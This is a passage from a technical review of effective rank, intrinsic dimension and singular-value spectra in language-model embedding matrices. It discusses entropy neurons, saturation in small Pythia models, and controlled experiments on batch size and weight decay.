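To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average value and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the measurement while holding the normalisation's divisor constant. This removed much of the change in loss for the entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

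The strongest of the six neurons acts as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss when the model is right and reducing it when the model is confidently wrong. In one experiment, the input to GPT-2 small was 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, which usually makes the model very confident during the repetition. Limiting this neuron to its average activation from the first 100 tokens reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, making the model even more confident.

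In GPT-2 small, the position vectors also lie mainly along the weakest token directions, so keeping token and position vectors apart could be another reason for the small singular values. This separation can't fully explain entropy neurons, because Stolfo and colleagues also found them in Llama 2 7B, which has no learned position vectors. In that model, entropy neurons write mostly to the weakest 40 of 4,096 directions.

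Stolfo and colleagues found more direct evidence about token frequency in Pythia-410M, where the effect of some neurons depends on how they change the logits along one direction, the vector of centred log token frequencies. For five such neurons, fixing the activation at its average changed the loss much less if the logits' component along this direction stayed constant. One of them brings the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies by suppressing common tokens, which suggests that the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often. This direction lies in the space of the V logits and need not match any single singular direction of the matrix.

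### Which readings survive intervention

A direction can matter to a model without having the meaning someone assigns to it. In the cross-lingual test by Acharya and colleagues, for example, the real unembedding directions did no better than random ones with the same spectrum (p = 0.95). This result gives no reason to think that the real directions contribute anything, though it doesn't rule that out.

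The best-supported claim is that weak unembedding directions can have important functions. Cancedda traced the damage from removing them to the first token, and Stolfo and colleagues traced the effect of entropy neurons to the normalisation. Xu's tests on the final hidden states of ten models also support the claim. A small singular value is therefore not enough to show that a model can do without a direction.

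The evidence on token frequency is more mixed. Cancedda reports that the first unembedding direction in Llama 2 also follows frequency, and the tokens listed for GPT-OSS's first direction are common words and punctuation. The neurons in Pythia show that a model can adjust its predictions along a frequency direction, but none of these experiments removes only the first singular direction and measures the effect on next-token predictions. The fire and ice deletions support interpreting two directions in one attention head as topics. No comparable experiment has tested the themes that Miyashita assigns to directions in GPT-OSS, Gemma and Qwen, so they remain hypotheses about what those directions do.

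## Effective rank across model sizes and during training

If representing text takes only a certain number of embedding directions, wide models should leave many directions unused and very narrow models should have too few. Researchers have studied wide models mostly by estimating the intrinsic dimension of token vectors, and narrow ones by tracking small models during training. Few measured the effective rank of an embedding matrix, so much of the evidence is indirect.

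### The intrinsic dimension of token embeddings

Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025), in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, measured the input embedding matrices of nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Their estimator, which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004, uses the distances r₁ to r₅ from each token to its five nearest neighbours:

local dimension = 1 / (average of log(r₅/rⱼ) for j = 1 to 4)

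In a space of many dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours are all at similar distances, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. With only two neighbours, the formula becomes 1/log(r₂/r₁). A second neighbour 10% further away than the first gives a dimension of about 10, and one 1% further away gives about 100. For a whole matrix, Kataiwa and colleagues average the logarithms over all tokens and then take the reciprocal.

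Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, reproduced six of these measurements, then removed the shortest 10% of the rows and measured again:

| Pythia model | Width d | Dimension, all rows | Redundancy | Dimension without the shortest rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 128 | 35 | 72% | |
| 70M | 512 | 30 | 94% | |
| 160M | 768 | 27 | 96% | 10 |
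| 410M | 1,024 | 25 | 98% | 9.5 |
| 1B | 2,048 | 37 | 98% | |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 32 | 98% | 9.9 |
| 2.8B | 2,560 | 34 | 99% | 10 |
| 6.9B | 4,096 | 78 | 98% | 15 |
| 12B | 5,120 | 122 | 98% | 17 |

Redundancy is 1 minus the ratio of the estimated dimension to the embedding width d. Kataiwa and colleagues conclude that it grows with model size, though nearly all the growth occurs below 410 million parameters. Most of the increase comes from d, which grows 20-fold between the 14M and 2.8B models while the estimated dimension stays between 25 and 37.

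For comparison, Kataiwa and colleagues estimated the dimension of three older sets of word vectors with 300 coordinates and got values from 13 to 25. For random vectors with 300 coordinates, they got 130. The true dimension of the random vectors is 300, so the estimator greatly underestimates high dimensions, but the gap between 25 and 130 still shows that the word vectors are far from random.

During training, the estimate fell sharply at first and then levelled off in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, though it was less stable in the smallest models. Some early fall is expected because the vectors start out random. Kataiwa and colleagues conjecture that frequent tokens quickly form groups while rare ones stay scattered.

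They also suggest a practical use. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that freezes a matrix and trains only a low-rank update to it. When they applied LoRA to the embedding matrix of Pythia-410M, updates with a rank below about 25, the matrix's estimated dimension, did clearly worse than those with a higher rank. But the rank of a useful update need not match the dimension of the original matrix, and the estimate falls to 9.5 without the shortest rows.

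### Why short rows matter so much

Suppose most token vectors have length ρ and are nearly perpendicular to each other, so that any two are about 1.41ρ apart. A vector close to the origin is only about ρ away from all of them, so a few very short vectors become the nearest neighbours of almost every token, all at nearly the same distance. The ratios r₅/rⱼ are then close to 1, which makes the estimate far too high.

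Quemy's controls support this explanation. Removing a random 10% of the rows raised the estimates slightly. In the four smaller Pythia models Quemy tested, removing just the shortest 1% caused almost the whole drop, and putting back a random quarter of the removed rows restored nearly all the original value. Scaling every row to length 1 also lowered the Pythia estimates to between 10 and 17.

The same thing happens in much larger models. Removing the shortest 10% of rows lowered the estimate from 63 to 20 for Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters), from 71 to 18 for GLM-4.7, and from 754 to 74 for Qwen 3.8-27B. Scaling the rows of Qwen 3.8-27B gave 34. The estimate for Gemma 4, whose rows all have the same length, stayed at 13.

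Quemy describes the corrected Pythia estimates as flat, although they rise from about 10 to 17 in the two largest models. In a test on artificial data, a related estimator was accurate up to about 15 dimensions and too low beyond that, so the true rise could be somewhat steeper. The rise is still far smaller than the one from 27 to 122 in the uncorrected estimates. The correction also raises the estimated redundancy, to 98.7% for the 160M model and 99.7% for the 12B model.

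None of this means that the matrices are low-rank, because a matrix with a low intrinsic dimension can still have full rank. Short rows can also increase the intrinsic dimension several times over while having little effect on the singular values, because each row adds only its squared length to the sum of the squared singular values.

### Shared geometry within model families

Models in the same family often share a tokeniser, so each row of one model's embedding matrix has a counterpart in the others. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared models of different widths within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair among 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated these similarities between models.

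The correlations were high among the GPT-2 models and among the output matrices of the Llama 3 models. They were low for Gemma 2 and for the input matrices of the Llama 3 models with untied embeddings. Lee and colleagues do not explain either exception, but the Llama 3 one is another reason to keep input and output matrices separate when comparing spectra.

If two models had identical similarities, their row-scaled matrices would have the same nonzero singular values, and the wider model would gain no directions from its extra width. A high correlation between the similarities guarantees much less. The squared similarities add up to the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values, so the correlation depends mostly on the strongest directions. Two models could share those directions but differ greatly in their smaller singular values, and therefore have different effective ranks.

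Lee and colleagues also approximated each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and found that most tokens had similar weights across models in the same family. They then counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the variance among a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. In GPT-2 medium, whose width is 1,024, their examples range from 508 directions for the token "56" to 635 for the fragment "oit".

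They interpret these counts as evidence that token embeddings lie on a lower-dimensional surface, but random points needed only 611 directions. This is because a sample of 1,200 random points varies more in some directions than in others by chance. The differences between tokens are more informative than the counts. The neighbours of "56" are other numbers, while those of "oit" are mostly unrelated fragments.

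This count is also dozens of times larger than the 15 that Quemy found for GPT-2 small with the Levina-Bickel estimator. The results differ mainly because Lee and colleagues count flat directions across a large neighbourhood, while the estimator measures how distances grow among a token's five nearest neighbours. The two models also have different widths.

### How two rank measures grow in feed-forward layers

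The choice of measure also affects how a result appears to depend on width. Jha and Reagen, who found that the entropy-based rank of feed-forward activations grows faster with layer width than the participation ratio does, fitted a power law for each of three model sizes:

rank ≈ constant × (layer width)^β

| Model | β for the entropy-based rank | β for the participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.88 ± 0.49 | 0.45 ± 0.78 |
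| 130M | 1.07 ± 0.29 | 0.60 ± 0.41 |
| 250M | 0.87 ± 0.35 | 0.41 ± 0.67 |

With these exponents, doubling the layer width multiplies the entropy-based rank by 1.8 to 2.1 and the participation ratio by 1.3 to 1.5. But the exponents for the participation ratio are very uncertain. All three margins of error include 1, which would mean growth proportional to the width, and two include 0, which would mean no growth.

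The result may not apply to embedding matrices. Jha and Reagen measured activations instead of weights and widened only the feed-forward layers, keeping the model width d at 512 or 768. In the output matrices Liu and colleagues measured, the participation ratio seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d, as it would in random matrices.

### What is missing for large models

Researchers have published very little about the effective rank of embedding matrices in large models. Studies of weight spectra often leave these matrices out. Andriianov and colleagues, for example, exclude token embeddings and the output head from their average effective rank. Quemy covers recent models with hundreds of billions of parameters but measures intrinsic dimension instead of effective rank, and leaves unembedding matrices for future work. Miyashita's decomposition of the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model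 comes closest, but it focuses on the top of the spectrum.

The missing effective-rank measurements require only the released weights and the eigenvalues of a d by d matrix. These take minutes to compute on ordinary hardware even when d is several thousand, so computing time does not explain the gap. Comparing prepared input and output matrices across one large model family would answer questions that the existing measurements leave open.

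Even for GPT-2 small, the published descriptions are incomplete. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) plots the spectrum of the model's centred embedding matrix and finds about 10 to 30 singular values that stand out above a much flatter remainder. The paper describes the matrix as a few signal directions plus noise, because the remainder closely matches a prediction from random matrix theory. But that prediction uses a covariance estimated from the embedding matrix itself. The matrix has 65 rows for every column, so such a prediction would fit almost any spectrum, and the match is not evidence that the remaining 740 or so directions are noise.

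### Saturation in small Pythia models

The claim that low rank harms small models comes from Godey and colleagues. They started from an observation by Pythia's developers, who had trained models of many sizes on 300 billion tokens and noticed that the smaller ones got worse at one test late in training. Godey and colleagues call this decline saturation. They measured successive checkpoints on 50,000 tokens from the training dataset and found that the loss eventually rose in models of up to 410 million parameters.

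For Pythia-160M, they also compared the best checkpoint with the final one on standard tests:

| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Lambada, perplexity (lower is better) | 24.6 | 32.9 |
| Lambada, accuracy | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| WikiText, perplexity (lower is better) | 30.5 | 33.4 |
| StoryCloze, accuracy | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| SciQ, accuracy | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC-Easy, accuracy | 46.5% | 43.2% |

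LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its broader context. Perplexity on LAMBADA rose by a third, and every other result also got worse.

To estimate how well the small models should have done, Godey and colleagues used a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and training tokens T:

loss = A/N^α + B/T^β + E

They took B, β and E from earlier work and fitted A and α to the Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters. On average, the smaller models' losses were about 8% above the prediction at their final checkpoints and about 4% above it at their best checkpoints. Part of the 4% gap is expected, because the learning rate had not finished decaying at the best checkpoints. The prediction is extrapolated from larger models, so the size of these gaps is less certain than the rise in loss.

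### A flat spectrum that suddenly becomes uneven

Godey and colleagues then looked at the unembedding matrices of the same models. In the small models, the spectrum flattened for much of training and came close to uniform. Then, at about the time performance fell, the largest singular value abruptly became much larger than the rest. The spectra of larger models were more stable and showed no clear trend.

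The effective rank of the small models first rose towards its maximum, d, and then dropped. A single large value can cause a big drop by itself only if it is extreme. In a spectrum of 768 otherwise equal values, the largest would have to be about 160 times as large as each of the others to halve the effective rank. So either the largest value became enormous or the other values also became less even.

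Godey and colleagues suggest that the dominant direction follows token frequency, but leave this for future work. They do not describe centring the matrices, so the dominant singular value could come from a long mean row, which has no effect on predictions. Computing the same curves from centred matrices would show how much of the drop remains.

The final hidden states of the small models also came to point in similar directions, as their average cosine similarity rose abruptly around the time of saturation. The loss rose in models of up to 410 million parameters, but the final hidden states were strongly anisotropic only in those with 160 million or fewer, not in Pythia-410M.

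### Two estimates of the rank that text requires

Godey and colleagues attribute saturation to the softmax bottleneck, meaning that the small models are too narrow for the high-rank distribution they have to match. They support this with two estimates of the rank a language model needs.

**Limited-rank heads on frozen models.** One experiment kept the layers of several trained models fixed, including Pythia models and Llama-7B, and replaced the unembedding matrix with a product AB of rank at most r, where A is V by r and B is r by d. A and B were trained on about 150 million tokens for many values of r, with the learning rate chosen separately for each. Performance began to drop noticeably when r fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size.

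This experiment sets the rank directly, so it shows that these particular hidden states are harder to use with a narrower head. But the frozen layers were trained with a full-rank head and may have spread information over all available directions. Layers trained together with a narrow head could arrange the same information differently. The threshold of 1,000 may therefore not apply to a model trained with a width of 768 from the start.

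For Pythia-1B, Godey and colleagues also compared the loss with the error of the best rank-r approximation of the original head (the W-error). The loss began to rise noticeably only when the W-error exceeded 0.6, which corresponds to losing 36% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. A low-rank head can therefore differ substantially from the original and still predict almost as well, because training adjusts it to reduce the loss rather than to match the original entries.

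**Tables of 5-grams.** The other estimate uses token counts instead of a neural network. Godey and colleagues counted five-token sequences in film reviews, Wikipedia articles and the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. They built a table of the observed probabilities, with a row for each four-token context and a column for each possible next token. Approximating the table with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions reduced the W-error to about half, but the error became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions.

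These numbers are weaker evidence about language models than they seem, because the softmax bottleneck concerns the logarithms of probabilities and the table contains the probabilities themselves. Rare contexts also distort the table, because a context that occurs only once gets a probability of 1 for the token that followed it and 0 for every other token, even if many others would have been reasonable.

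In the extreme case where every context occurs once, each squared singular value is the number of contexts that one token follows. The best approximation of rank r then keeps the r most common next tokens and ignores the rest. A W-error of 0.5 means that the ignored tokens follow 25% of the contexts, and in ordinary English the 1,000 to 2,000 most common words cover roughly three quarters of the text. So a table with no information about which contexts are similar could give much the same curve. The estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions may largely reflect how many distinct tokens the text uses.

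**A bound on the loss.** Godey and colleagues also prove a theorem about an ideal head W* that receives perfect hidden states. A small change to W* changes the loss at most in proportion to the size of the change. By the Eckart-Young theorem, the smallest change that reduces W* to rank d has a size of

√(s²_{d+1} + s²_{d+2} + … + s²_V)

where the s's are the singular values of W*. The best head of rank d has a loss no higher than that of this truncated version, so the extra loss from the limited rank is at most proportional to the same quantity, once d is close enough to V. This is an upper limit on the harm. It does not show that a limited rank must cause any, and Godey and colleagues call the connection loose.

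### Why the timing does not establish a cause

Pythia-160M has a width of 768 throughout training, yet its best checkpoint makes better predictions than its final one. A narrow head may explain why small models do worse than large ones, but it can't by itself explain why a small model gets worse during training. The limited width would also have to change how training proceeds, for example by making the weights unstable once the available directions are full. The spectrum flattens before the drop, which fits this explanation, but these experiments don't test it.

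The causal order could also run from the hidden states to the matrix. For one prediction, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is

(p − y)hᵀ

where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. If all the hidden states h point in nearly the same direction, every update changes W mainly along that direction. A collapse of the hidden states could then create the dominant singular value.

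A third factor could cause both changes. Besides being narrower, small Pythia models have fewer layers than large ones, and their developers trained them at higher learning rates, which can move the mean row and so change the spectrum.

The sample is also small. Godey and colleagues could follow saturation only in Pythia, because no other suite in this size range had enough public checkpoints. The smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, did not have strongly anisotropic final hidden states. GPT-2 small did, but without its checkpoints the researchers could not tell whether its performance had fallen. They therefore do not claim that all small models saturate. Kulkarni and colleagues later found that effective rank can fall substantially without any loss of performance.

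*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) looked for signs of problems in other parts of the network by comparing each layer's activations at successive checkpoints with those at the end of training. It covered five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20% of training, the feed-forward activations of the largest model had an average similarity of 0.8 to their final state, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest models.

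Diehl Martinez and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the matrices through which the attention and feed-forward layers write to the residual stream, divided by the number of available dimensions. This ratio settled early in large models but kept falling in small ones, especially in their later layers. Attention layers with a high effective rank also tended to settle early. This correlation was perfect in Pythia-70M, but that model has only six layers. In feed-forward layers, the correlation was weak for most model sizes. The researchers describe the relationship as purely correlational.

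They did not measure the embedding matrices, but their results suggest that the instability of small Pythia models is not confined to the unembedding matrix. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a related difference between the predictions of small and large models. Models that differ only in their random seed first become more alike during training and then diverge. Only the larger models later become more alike again. An explanation of saturation based only on the rank of the unembedding matrix would have to account for these differences too.

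### Hidden states follow a different course

Many papers on "representation rank" measure hidden states, whose spectrum can change independently of the spectrum of any weight matrix. A drop in the effective rank of the hidden states is therefore not evidence that the effective rank of the unembedding matrix has dropped, or vice versa.

The final normalisation can also change the geometry of the hidden states before they reach the unembedding matrix. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces and that training adjusts their final LayerNorm in a way that favours isotropy. Godey and colleagues also saw nearly isotropic final hidden states in the larger models. Transformers are therefore not inevitably anisotropic, and measurements taken before and after the final normalisation may differ.

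Hidden states also change differently from token vectors during training. The intrinsic dimension of Pythia's input embeddings falls sharply at the start. AIRI, a Russian research institute, reports that the intrinsic dimension of hidden states first rises, to no more than 60, and then gradually falls.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, give the most detailed history of effective rank during training. They took the last token's final hidden state from each of about 10,000 texts and computed the exponential of the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which is the squared variant of effective rank. In OLMo-2 and Pythia models, this measure collapsed during learning-rate warmup, then grew two- to threefold, and then fell again, while the loss fell almost steadily throughout.

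During the expansion, the predictions of Pythia models came to resemble those of a simple model that predicts from the longest matching context in the training text. On the test questions, this context was five tokens or fewer in 89% of cases, so the resemblance mainly reflects knowledge of short phrases. The resemblance peaked near the end of the expansion, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose mostly during the later contraction.

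In these models, a lower effective rank of hidden states therefore went together with better performance, the opposite of the pattern in the unembedding matrices of the small models that saturated. Li and colleagues stress that their findings, too, are mainly correlations. The weak directions can also still matter after the contraction. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions of Pythia-1B's hidden states, its accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 84% to 23%, slightly below chance. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 85%.

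To investigate what could cause the expansion and contraction, they trained a much simpler model with linear features, a linear head and the usual cross-entropy loss. It reproduced the whole sequence only when some tokens were more frequent than others and the width was smaller than the vocabulary. The model first separated the frequent tokens and became more confident about them, which raised the effective rank. Rare tokens separated later and mostly reused directions that were already strong, which lowered the effective rank again. The contraction disappeared when all tokens were equally frequent or when there was enough width for every token. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, the effective rank only rose. Limited width therefore shapes the spectrum in the simplified model, but no one has tested whether the same mechanism operates in a full transformer.

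Most of these training histories come from Pythia and OLMo. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) adds checkpoints of EuroBERT and SmolLM2, two more recent model families.

Training after pretraining changes the effective rank of the hidden states again. Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Tülu 3.1, through three stages of this training. Fine-tuning on example answers and then training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers both raised the effective rank, while reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers lowered it. After reinforcement learning, the model did better than before on a set of mathematics problems when it had 16 attempts at each, but worse when it had 256. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model explore more varied solutions, though reinforcement learning changed much besides the rank.

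## Experiments that vary training settings and measure rank

The small Pythia models differ from the larger ones in more than width, so comparing them can't show whether a low effective rank harms performance. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small models under controlled settings and found that batch size and weight decay strongly affect the effective rank of the unembedding matrix. They also found that effective rank is a poor predictor of performance.

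### The 108 models

The models follow the OLMo design and come in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings. Their widths are 64, 128, 256, 384, 512 and 768. All have six layers, so depth does not vary with width as it does in Pythia. They also all have a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and separate input and output embedding matrices. Like Pythia, they were trained on the Pile.

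The baseline run at each size uses 8 billion tokens, batches of 32 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, and a weight decay of 0.1. The other runs change these settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Batch size, in sequences | 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 |
| Weight decay | 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 |
| Learning rate, relative to the default for that size | 0.1, 1, 10 |
| Final learning rate, relative to the peak | 0, 1%, 10% |
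| Training tokens, in billions | 8, 32, 64, 128 |

These lists add up to 18 runs per size, but all five include the baseline, so the 108 models cover 84 different combinations of size and settings. The learning rates are uncertain because the main text gives multipliers of 0.1, 10 and 100, while the appendix gives the values in the table.

### What raises and lowers the effective rank

| Change | Effective rank | Loss on the Pile |
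|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | rises | falls, then rises again |
| Stronger weight decay | rises | rises in the smallest models, falls in larger ones if the increase is moderate |
| Higher learning rate | changes little | depends on model size |
| Final learning rate of 10% instead of 0 or 1% | rises | rises |
| More tokens | rises | falls |

Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the effect of batch size to token frequency. In a small batch, a few frequent tokens supply most of the gradient, and their repeated, similar updates push the rows of the matrix towards similar directions. Rare tokens supply only occasional, inconsistent gradients. The gradient formula (p − y)hᵀ suggests a possible mechanism. The rows of all tokens absent from a batch's targets move away from the same hidden states, as the rows of unused tokens do. A token that makes up one millionth of the text occurs in about 6%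 of batches of 32 sequences but about 65% of batches of 512, so fewer rows move together when batches are large.

The experiments do not test this mechanism directly, and the number of updates could also matter. With 8 billion tokens, a model makes about 122,000 updates at batch size 32 but only about 7,600 at batch size 512. Fewer updates give the matrix less opportunity to move from its random starting values, which have an effective rank close to 100% of the width. But the number of updates can't be the whole explanation, because the runs with 128 billion tokens at batch size 512 also make about 122,000 updates and still end with a higher effective rank than the baseline.

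Those runs don't isolate the effect of more tokens, because the batch size grows with the token budget. Comparing the runs with 8 and 128 billion tokens, both at a batch size of 512, would separate the effect of tokens from that of batch size, although the longer run would also make 16 times as many updates.

Weight decay has the opposite effect on some matrices in the attention layers. An attention head uses the product of its query and key matrices to decide which tokens to attend to. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, show that weight decay reduces the rank of this product. An example with single numbers illustrates why. If a product ab has to equal s, the penalty a² + b² is smallest when a = b = √s, where it equals 2s. The penalty on the product is therefore proportional to s rather than s². As s shrinks, the gradient of a penalty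 on s² shrinks too, but the gradient of a penalty on s stays constant, so it can push weak directions to zero.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found the same effect in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. A weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product, but at the usual value of 0.1 the rank was still close to the maximum that the attention head size allows. The argument about products does not carry over directly to an unembedding matrix, because that matrix multiplies hidden states, which have no weight decay of their own. Any claim that weight decay raises or lowers "the rank of a model" therefore has to specify the matrix.

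Changes to the architecture had smaller effects. Moving the normalisation layers, replacing the activation function or training on a different web corpus changed the effective rank by less than 3 percentage points. Weight tying raised it by 3 to 7.5 points:

| Model | Effective rank, untied | Effective rank, tied | Loss, untied | Loss, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-4M | 48.7% | 56.2% | 6.68 | 6.78 |
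| OLMo-28M | 74.4% | 81.0% | 4.97 | 5.00 |
| OLMo-75M | 84.6% | 87.6% | 4.62 | 4.59 |

The effective rank rose at all three sizes, but the loss improved only in the largest model.

### How much of the drop comes from one shared direction

Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the average cosine similarity between the rows of each unembedding matrix. Larger batches, stronger weight decay, more tokens and a higher final learning rate all lowered this similarity and raised the effective rank. These results mostly support the paper's introduction, which calls the relation between the two measures monotonic. A later section calls it "non-monotonic" and reports that low-rank matrices tend to have similar rows, but that some high-rank matrices do too.

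High cosine similarity between rows limits the effective rank, which explains both the trend and the exceptions. In OLMo-4M, the average cosine similarity is 0.91. If all the rows had the same length, at least 91% of the sum of squares would lie along the direction of the mean row. Even if the other 63 singular values were equal, the effective rank could not exceed 55% of the width, and the measured value is 49%.

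| Model | Width | Average cosine similarity | Highest possible effective rank | Measured effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-4M, untied | 64 | 0.91 | 55% | 49% |
| OLMo-4M, tied | 64 | 0.87 | 62% | 56% |
| OLMo-28M, untied | 384 | 0.79 | 79% | 74% |
| OLMo-28M, tied | 384 | 0.69 | 85% | 81% |
| OLMo-75M, untied | 768 | 0.66 | 88% | 85% |
| OLMo-75M, tied | 768 | 0.56 | 91% | 88% |

In all six models, one shared direction can account for roughly three quarters or more of the gap between the measured effective rank and 100%. The calculation is approximate because real rows differ in length, but it suggests that the apparent collapse in these matrices is mostly a long mean row, which the softmax cancels. If so, the centred matrices would have a much higher effective rank, which would help explain why the uncentred values are a poor guide to the loss.

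The same calculation may explain why wide models seem less sensitive to training settings. At a width of 768, a model with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 could still have an effective rank of 70%, because a single dominant direction matters less among 768 than among 64. This also produces exceptions to the trend when models of different widths are plotted together. Kulkarni and colleagues propose a different explanation for the lower sensitivity, which is that a wide model would have to lose many more directions than a narrow one to reach the same percentage.

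A long mean row would also fit the effect of weight decay. The entries of p − y add up to zero, so the gradients alone can't move the mean row. Adam's rescaling can move it, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero at every step. The learning-rate results fit this explanation less well, because the shift that Stollenwerk and colleagues saw at high learning rates should also lower the uncentred effective rank, but the learning rate made little difference in these models.

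Partition-function isotropy was close to 0.5 in most of the models and fell mainly when weight decay was low. Low weight decay leaves larger weights, which would lower isotropy even if the directions of the rows stayed the same, although Kulkarni and colleagues describe isotropy as independent of magnitude.

The final hidden states had a higher effective rank than the unembedding matrices and varied much less between runs.

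### How well effective rank predicts performance

Models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss on held-out text from the Pile, but models with similar losses varied widely in effective rank. Among the 28M models with a loss near 5, the effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of the width (about 154 to 307 directions). Among the 4M models with a loss around 6.5, it ranged from 10% to 80%. The worst models were trained with high learning rates that decayed only to 10% of the peak, and they did not have the lowest effective rank. Many other poor models had a high effective rank because they were trained on few tokens with large batches.

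To measure the relationship, Kulkarni and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. A negative value here means that a higher effective rank goes with a lower loss. Asterisks mark values that are statistically significant at the 5% level:

| Loss measured on | No adjustment | Adjusted for size and tokens | Adjusted for all training settings |
|---|---|---|---|
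| The Pile | −0.70* | −0.21* | −0.13 |
| Program code from another dataset | −0.67* | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| The Pile, after quantisation | −0.69* | −0.23* | −0.21* |
| Program code, after quantisation | −0.66* | −0.07 | −0.22* |
| Python code, after fine-tuning on it | −0.63* | 0.04 | |
| Mathematical text, after fine-tuning on it | −0.64* | 0.01 | −0.18 |
| The Pile, after fine-tuning on Python | −0.59* | 0.02 | −0.18 |
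| The Pile, after fine-tuning on mathematics | −0.63* | −0.03 | −0.18 |

The unadjusted correlations are strong largely because bigger models have both lower loss and higher effective rank. Adding effective rank to a prediction based on size, compute and tokens explained almost none of the remaining variation in loss. For program code, loss on the Pile was a much better predictor than effective rank.

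Not all the statistics agree. When Kulkarni and colleagues adjusted for size and tokens with a scaling law instead of a linear fit, the correlation on the Pile was −0.72. They say this suggests that effective rank captures something the scaling law does not. But the adjusted correlations for all five geometric measures are close to the unadjusted ones, so the scaling law may have removed little of the effect of size. The fully adjusted correlation, given as −0.13, appears as −0.26 in another table.

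Adjusting for every training setting can also hide an effect of effective rank on the loss. If large batches lowered the loss by raising the effective rank, holding the batch size constant would remove most of that effect from the comparison. A weak adjusted correlation therefore means that effective rank adds little information about the loss once the settings are known, but rank may still affect the loss.

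The adjusted correlation was close to zero in the two smallest sizes and between −0.22 and −0.26 in the next three, none of them significant. In the 75M models, the widest in the study, it was −0.48 and significant. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that their batch sizes were more often too large for the small models, which kept the effective rank high while the loss got worse. With 18 runs per size and four or five settings to adjust for, the pattern is only weak evidence, but the weak overall result may not extend to wider models.

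Quantisation stores a trained model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but adds rounding errors. This was the only kind of test in which the fully adjusted correlations were significant. In the 4M models, the loss after quantisation rose almost steadily as the effective rank fell. Most of the 28M models followed the same trend, while the 75M results were inconsistent. The 4M models with the weakest weight decay had a good loss and a very low effective rank before quantisation, then deteriorated severely. Weak weight decay affects more than the rank, so it could have caused the deterioration in some other way. The appendix reports that the models least affected by quantisation tended to have a lower effective rank, which contradicts the main text.

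**Fine-tuning and forgetting.** After fine-tuning on Python code, models with similar effective ranks could have very different losses on that code. Their losses on the Pile, which show how much they had forgotten, were similar whatever their effective rank had been. The models with the weakest weight decay, which had the most uneven spectra, still tended to do best on the Pile after fine-tuning.

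Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay helped models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters learn new tasks. In one comparison, raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 slightly increased the pretraining loss, from 2.609 to 2.621, but improved performance after fine-tuning. They conjecture that the improvement comes partly from the lower rank of the attention products. They also found that weight decay reduced overfitting and made information in the hidden states easier to extract, so the attention rank is only one possible explanation.

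### Testing whether low rank causes saturation

To test Godey and colleagues' explanation for saturation, Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M. The architectures differed only in the order of operations within each layer. In Pythia, the attention and feed-forward parts read the same hidden state in parallel, while in the OLMo model the feed-forward part reads the hidden state after attention has updated it.

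| Model | Effective rank during training | Loss late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | drops sharply near the end | rises |
| OLMo-14M, same training conditions | no collapse | does not rise |
| OLMo-14M, 8 billion tokens, batch size 32 | falls gradually to a low value | does not rise |

The run with 8 billion tokens is a counterexample to the claim that a low effective rank is enough to cause saturation. The comparison with Pythia-14M is imperfect because that model trained on 300 billion tokens, but both models trained for well over 100,000 updates. The run under Pythia's conditions also shows that not every small model saturates after long training.

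Kulkarni and colleagues go further in their introduction, concluding that low effective rank is neither necessary nor sufficient to explain saturation. These three runs don't support the claim that it is unnecessary, because the only model whose loss rose also had a collapsing spectrum. Supporting that claim would require a model whose loss rises while its effective rank stays high.

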